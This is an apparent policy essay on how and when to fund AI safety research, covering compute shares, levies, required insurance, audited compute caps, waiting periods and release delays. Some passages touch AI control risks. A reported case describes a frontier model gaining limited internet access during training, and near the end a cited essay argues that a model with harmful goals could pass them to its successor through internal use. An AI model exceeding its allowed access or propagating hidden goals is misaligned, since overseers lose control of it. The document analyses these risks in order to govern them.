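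Suppose a donor has $100 million for safety research that takes two years. The donor can spend it now, on weak models, or in two years, on strong ones. Each year there is a 20% chance that the hazard arrives, and research finished after that is worthless. The early research is ready after two years and has a 64% chance of being in time. The late research is ready after four years and has a 41% chance. If a late dollar achieves m times as much as an early one, waiting wins when

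m × 41% > 64%

so a late dollar has to achieve about 1.6 times as much. The next table varies the chance that the hazard arrives.

| Yearly chance that the hazard arrives | Early research is in time | Late research is in time | Waiting wins if a late dollar achieves more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 1.2 times as much |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 1.6 times as much |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 2.0 times as much |
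| 50% | 25% | 6% | 4.0 times as much |

Earning 5% interest while waiting lowers the 1.6 to 1.4. But if the hazard is certain to arrive in three years, late research can't help, however productive it is.

The blog post's estimate can be used to calculate m. Suppose engineering makes up half of the project's cost and time. Cutting engineering to a quarter of its former size shrinks the whole project to 62.5%, so a dollar spent later buys 1.6 times as much and the research takes 15 months instead of 24. Waiting is then better as long as the yearly chance of the hazard is below about 31%. If engineering is only a fifth of the project, that threshold falls to about 9%.

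When to pay for safety research therefore depends on the type of research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main difficulty is turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter. AI was already automating much of the technical work, but Africa thought it unlikely to replace human judgement on those questions within 18 months. By this reasoning, large experiments can often wait, but working out what to test should start early.

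Diminishing returns also favour spending some of the budget early and some late. If spending it all early and spending it all late had the same expected benefit, an even split would achieve about 60% more than either, using Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3. Even if late research were ten times as productive for the same spending, the best plan at a 20% yearly hazard would put about 7% of the budget into early work.

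This calculation adds the early and late results together, but early work may also make late work better. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions the claim that most useful safety work will happen just before the critical moment. If AI systems multiply what human researchers can already do, training researchers and finding good questions early makes every dollar spent later more valuable. If AI adds its own research to that of humans, early work matters less.

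Money and people may also be most useful at different times. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for AI research to become fully automated soon. Funders may do more good by preparing for a later date, because organisations need time to grow before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for money sooner, at $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two to three years, partly to pay for automated research.

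The models that make late safety research productive may be the same ones the research is meant to make safe. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If m rises sharply only when such a model appears, the hazard may have arrived too, and a two-year project started then would finish too late. Late funding works best for short projects, or if the lab can pause after reaching the capability.

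A lab that relies on sales may have to spend late on safety, even when spending early would have been better, and accept a lower chance of finishing the work in time.

### Which results rest on measurements

In these models, large spending on safety can be justified even if people care little about distant generations. Jones gives those generations no weight, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who strongly discounts the future can still end up paying for safety. But in Growiec and Prettner's work, as Tan describes it, people become more impatient as the risk of catastrophe rises and invest less in reducing it, which could delay when a society starts to pay.

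The models conflict most clearly over speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can use faster growth to achieve safety sooner, while the competitors in Tan's model deploy too soon. Both models could be right about different situations, since a government strong enough to control the labs would bring the world closer to having a planner. The disagreement over whether donors should spend 5% or 35% a year is harder to settle because it depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

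| Model | Inputs based on data | Inputs the authors had to guess or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Economic growth, and how quickly extra consumption loses value | How technology and safety spending change the hazard |
| Jones | Value of a life, and consumption per person | Size of the AI risk, and how much spending reduces it |
| Cook and Corlouer | Past investment returns, donors' wealth and past grants | Difficulty of the problem, and returns to research and influence |

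Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The survey measures what researchers believe rather than the risk itself, and his main estimate uses 1%.

The assumption that coding time halves each year, used in the choice between early and late research, is also a guess. A lab could test it by repeating an old safety project with a newer model and comparing the cost and time with the original's, though this wouldn't measure any benefit from knowing better which project to choose.

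## Ways to pay for safety before revenue arrives

When a model becomes dangerous before its developer makes a profit, someone other than customers has to pay for the safety work that takes years. A rule could require labs to set aside part of their spending for safety, which in the early years would come mostly from investors. Governments and donors can fund the work directly, and insurers can charge labs for the danger they create. Governments can also slow the arrival of dangerous models, which leaves more time to raise the money and do the work.

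| Arrangement | Who pays | When money flows | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Customers | After sales | It raises very little in the early years |
| Share of compute or research spending | Investors at first, customers later | While the lab builds models | The lab relabels other work as safety |
| Grants and donations | Taxpayers and donors | When budgets and donors allow | Outsiders can't do work that has to happen inside a lab |
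| Levy on training runs | Labs, often with investors' money | During training | It comes too late for the model in training |
| Required insurance | Labs, through premiums | Before the insured activity starts, then yearly | Insurers refuse, or can't judge the risk |
| Waiting period | Labs, through lost time | It raises no money | Short waits don't help long projects |

A two-year project to build Anthropic's ASL-3 protections needed money by May 2023. A rule that gave 5% of revenue to safety would have raised about $2 million in all of 2023.

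### A fixed share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) contains the best-known proposal for a fixed share. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At the time, by the estimates it cites, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

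A research budget is a good base for a rule on minimum safety spending because a lab has one before it has any sales. If the minimum were a third of research and development spending, OpenAI would have had to spend $2.6 billion on safety in 2024. Its Superalignment team reportedly got computing worth perhaps $50 million to $100 million a year.

The table compares 5% of Anthropic's revenue with 5% of its compute and infrastructure cost to show how much the choice of base matters. Its figures for the first half of 2026 combine totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) with quarterly revenue from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

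| Quarter | 5% of revenue | 5% of compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $19 million | $47 million |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $236 million | $169 million |
| Apr–June 2026 | $580 million | $278 million |

Just before Anthropic activated ASL-3, safety funding based on compute would have raised two and a half times as much as funding based on revenue. A year later, funding based on revenue would have raised more. A share of operating profit would have raised nothing until April 2026.

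A safety budget set as a share of compute also grows more steadily than one set as a share of revenue. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the revenue-based budget rises thirtyfold and the compute-based budget sixfold. If returns diminish as fast as Cook and Corlouer assumed, thirty times the money buys less than three times the research, so a safety team would do better with more money at the start and slower growth afterwards.

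As Kahn points out, Anthropic's customers can leave while its computing contracts continue, so a bad year would shrink a revenue share but not a compute share. The lab would then have to pay the compute share when it had little money to spare. A rule could require the larger of the two amounts, which would protect safety work both before a lab has large sales and after it loses them.

### Taking computing from customers or from research

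A lab that gives more computing to safety has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that uses 50% of its computing for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the extra safety computing comes from customers, stronger models arrive on the same dates but the lab has less to sell. If it comes from research on stronger models, each model arrives later. Safety researchers then have more time, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model and waits longer for the benefits of the final one.

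Whether a lab gives up less by taking computing for extra safety work from customers or from research on stronger models depends on how much computing customers will get once development is finished. In Gan's main case, it should come from customers if they will eventually get more than 63.5% of the computing. Below that level, some should come from research too. The choice also depends on how the lab divides its computing now. Gan found from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Such a lab gives up less by taking computing from research, even if customers could later use every chip freed.

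Gan also finds that safety work paid for by customers should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, early safety work lowers the chance to 51%, and customers give up about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting figures are assumptions, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger.

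In the cases Gan tested, spending a constant share on safety, fixed in advance, does almost as well as following a rule chosen after learning how safety research works. This result is weaker if safety research also makes models more capable, as some of it does.

Gan assumes that halving the computing power for capability research slows progress by about 29%. On the same assumption, moving a third of that computing power to safety would slow progress by about 18%. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, so it has a strong reason to wait for a rule that covers all labs.

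### Checking that the share is real

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed much larger shares. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs might have to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including research on stronger models.

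The lab would publish all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide which projects count as safety. If the lab secretly used the computing power to improve its models, its competitors would get the improvements too. But some safety research, such as a study of how to get around a lab's filters, is dangerous to publish, and the lab could hide other work under each exception.

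A lab can comply with a cap on capability research without proving that any of its work counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15% of a lab's computing from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. In their example, a lab without a cap spends 64% of its computing on capability research and 4% on other research. Under the cap, the lab could use the freed computing for safety or sell it to customers, which would raise revenue while the cap slowed the hazard.

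The lab would log the user, chip type and running time of every job. It would then classify each job, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) also prefers to count doubtful work as capability research, because labs would otherwise redescribe their projects to escape the cap.

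Even a good audit leaves some error. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) estimates that extra checks could limit this error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error would be larger than a 5% safety share. It would matter much less for a cap that cuts capability research from 64% to 15%.

A lab can also start giving safety a fixed share of its computing when models reach a certain level of ability, whatever the lab earns. The blog post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes giving safety a quarter of all computing once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post cites an estimate that AI able to outperform the top human experts would score 210.

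At the pace Epoch measured, 14 points a year, models would go from 205 to 210 in about four months, so a two-year project that started at 205 would finish about 20 months late. For the project to finish by 210, funding would have to start at about 182. ptd concedes that the proposed share isn't enough and defends it mainly as a precedent that companies might accept.

### Grants and levies

Even a lab with the money has another reason to spend too little on safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains that much of this research has high fixed costs upfront and that rivals can use the results. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of five labs $30 million in accident costs. No lab would pay for it alone, although together they would save $150 million.

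Economists use the same reasoning to justify public research grants. Grants also have the advantage that researchers receive them before starting work, without anyone having to sell anything first, as with Britain's funding of April 2023.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. For example, a government could promise to pay for a reliable test for hidden goals in a model. It would pay only if someone succeeded, so researchers would have to cover their living expenses and computing in the meantime. A rich lab could afford that, but a university group would probably need a grant first.

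Grants work less well for tasks that only a lab can do. An outside researcher can study how models deceive people, but can't secure Anthropic's data centres or test a model that a lab keeps secret. A government could give a lab money for security, but the lab might have paid for the same work anyway, and taxpayers would then be helping its shareholders.

A levy on large training runs would make the labs pay for the grants. A lab would owe it as soon as it trained a large model, even if it had no customers. The amount raised would depend on which computing the levy covered. In 2024, a 10% levy would have raised around $50 million from OpenAI if it covered only the training runs behind named models, and $500 million if it covered all research compute. A levy on large runs alone would also give labs a reason to spend more on small ones.

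A levy on a model's training run would usually raise money only months before the model's release. That money could pay for a filter, but a two-year project would have to rely on levies from earlier models. Gan notes that Jones has raised the idea of a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax could raise money earlier, when a lab or its cloud provider bought the chips, and officials can count chips more easily than training runs. It would also apply to chips that run finished models for customers.

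Neither charge would cover every developer. An American levy would not have applied to the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, and a 10% levy on that model's final training run would have raised only about $1.5 million.

A flat levy also gives a careful lab no advantage over a careless one. Trout criticizes the US oil spill fund for this. The fund's main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so an oil company pays the same rate however well it maintains its ships. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

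### Required insurance and bonds

Insurers can charge careless firms more. Because they pay for accidents, they also have a reason to inspect their customers, set conditions and fund research on preventing accidents. But an insured company has less to lose, so it may take less care. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and that frontier AI is a promising case. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

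Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. Trout therefore wants the law to require only the few frontier labs to insure against named catastrophic risks, with a coverage limit of about $2 billion or more.

A weaker requirement, such as $100 million of general cover, would achieve little because insurers would compete for the business and wait to see what went wrong. Large labs could also use a captive, an insurance company that they own. Trout would ban labs from using captives to meet the requirement because a captive wouldn't challenge its parent's decisions. For the same reason, a lab shouldn't be able to meet it by holding enough cash.

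Labs might be unable to find insurers under the stronger requirement. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. That is about five times Anthropic's revenue in 2023, so investors would have had to pay for the policy if the law had required it then. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales brought in that much in less than two days.

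Trout suggests that the labs form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover together. A mutual would solve the problem of research that helps rivals. In the example of the $100 million project, it would insure all five labs, so it could pay for the project and keep the full $150 million of savings. The mutual would be less likely to fund research into completely new ways of building AI, because that would not reduce claims from its members' existing models.

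American nuclear plants have a mutual insurer of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. To buy its insurance, an owner must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections affect the premiums. But the industry set up both only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Plant operators were already required to have liability insurance, which they bought from another company. That insurance did not prevent the accident, though nobody can tell how many others it prevented.

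Trout's opponents also doubt that anyone can judge which AI lab is riskier. Trout accepts that premiums might at first depend on simple measures such as the size of a lab's operations. Such premiums would discourage dangerous work but wouldn't reward labs for doing it carefully. An insurer could still refuse to cover a lab that lacked particular safeguards, as some cyber insurers do with companies that don't require two-factor authentication.

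Insurers have a mixed record in other fields. The NotPetya cyberattack cost them about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums that year. They coped much worse with the 2020 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers can handle a danger they know about but can't measure, and do very badly with one they haven't thought of. AI may produce many dangers that insurers haven't thought of. No company can insure against human extinction, although work that prevents smaller disasters might also make extinction less likely.

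With a bond, a guarantor pays for the damage and then tries to recover the money from the developer. In Texas, bond requirements drove many small oil producers with poor records out of the industry. A $2 billion bond would probably do the same to small AI developers, because they lack the assets a guarantor would want to see, but it would hardly affect a lab with as much cash as Anthropic. The money pays for harm only after it happens, so any prevention has to come from the inspections, conditions and research that accompany the guarantee.

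### Laws that apply by revenue or by compute

Lawmakers also have to decide which companies a safety rule covers. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also report its risk assessments and what part outside evaluators played in them.

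If this law had been in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company would have been exempt from these duties because its 2024 revenue was $386 million. Its sales passed $500 million in spring 2025, but the duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so they would have started in January 2026, more than seven months after the hazard date. The law's lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply regardless of revenue.

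In practice this would have changed little, since Anthropic already had a published safety policy and chose to activate ASL-3. The gap matters more for a lab that would not act without a law. Safe Superintelligence could raise billions of dollars and build a very capable model without ever reaching $500 million in sales. Trout estimates that xAI's yearly sales were about $100 million at the end of 2024, when it already had one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. xAI would also have been below the $500 million threshold, unless officials had counted Elon Musk's other companies as affiliates.

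A revenue test spares small companies the cost of paperwork, and officials can check it easily. But it measures whether a lab can pay for safety from sales, and the labs that most need early rules often can't.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", whatever its developer earns, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project. The developer must then notify the authorities, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. At the prices behind the Kimi K2.5 estimate, a training run of that size costs about $25 million, and one at California's limit costs about $250 million. A lab could pay for either run with investors' money alone.

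Compute tests become less reliable as training gets more efficient. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is below both the European and Californian limits. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, which would put it above the European limit but below the Californian one.

A test based on research spending would cover some of the labs that the other tests miss. Z.ai spent roughly $300 million on research in 2024 and MiniMax spent $189 million, so a $100 million threshold would have included both, although neither had more than $45 million in sales. A lab could try to stay under the threshold by moving research to another company or calling it product development. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by applying a rule to any lab that exceeds either a compute or a spending threshold.

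Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. That approval could delay the lab's income, but it would come too late to prevent theft or accidents during development. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs, where they could act earlier. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

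### Waiting periods and pauses

If labs can't earn revenue sooner, they could delay the hazard. In the test R ≤ H − D, each month added to H reduces the funding gap by a month, provided that revenue isn't delayed too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

The more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came in November. It calls for a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a lab develops a much more capable model, during which the lab could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

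During the waiting period, a lab could sell the new model while its own researchers waited to use it, so revenue could arrive on time while the next hazard was delayed. Delaying the release, by contrast, would postpone the income too.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training. Parekh reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to mind at first.

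These measures would probably gain less time than their length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume the wait applies throughout the acceleration.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
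|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic would keep doing research in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Even the longest of these delays is short compared with the larger funding gaps. Five extra months would have cut Anthropic's gap for two-year ASL-3 work from 35 months to 30, though they would have closed the four-month gap for a Mythos Preview filter. Lifland wants a longer wait and thinks reaching a very low risk would take many years of slower progress. Slowing for that long would probably need an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter.

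OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also suited work that could be done quickly. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI could still sell its existing models during both pauses.

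A company made these decisions about its own work. Of the twelve safety policies METR compared, eight set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting release, but the companies themselves judge whether those conditions are met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. A slowdown that starts when Anthropic is ahead could protect its lead. This is a good reason for a public agency to set the terms, though it doesn't make the waiting period a bad idea.

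During a waiting period, a lab could say that its new model was off limits to researchers while using it on computers that no inspector could see. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need the same audited computing records as limits on research do.

### The cost of delaying release

Keeping a model off the market is easier to check but may leave the most serious hazards in place. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the greatest danger comes when a lab uses a powerful model to build its successor. If that model has harmful goals, it may pass them on long before the public can buy access to either model. Delaying release does not prevent this, and it widens the gap between the models the lab has and the ones everyone else knows about.

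In the essay's example, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for four months by late June 2026 without releasing it to the public. During such a delay, outside researchers can't study the model, most companies can't use it to repair their software, and governments have less evidence of how fast AI is improving. Releasing the model to selected partners provides only some of the benefits of a public release.

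The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially in biology, where defence is harder than in computing. Public release also lets competitors copy a model or use it in their own research, which could bring the next hazard closer. The essay still tentatively advises against delaying release unless the lab also slows development and internal use.

Delaying a release also costs the lab money it might have spent on safety. By the earlier estimate, delaying GPT-5 by three months would have postponed up to $1.35 billion of gross profit, and the lab would have lost some of that permanently if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime. A lab that relies on sales would then have to cut spending or ask its investors for more money, while still paying for its computing contracts.

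The essay suggests that a lab with a model that can automate much of AI research should release it to the public before using it for the lab's own research, reversing the usual order. The lab would then earn revenue and learn from customers' experience before the model helped to build a more dangerous one. At GPT-5's estimated profits, a 90-day wait would bring in the same $1.35 billion, some of which could pay for safety work on the successor.

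The lab would still need money from older products or investors to pay for the first release's filters. If a model is too dangerous for the public, the lab can't release it first and has to pay for the safeguards without any income from it.
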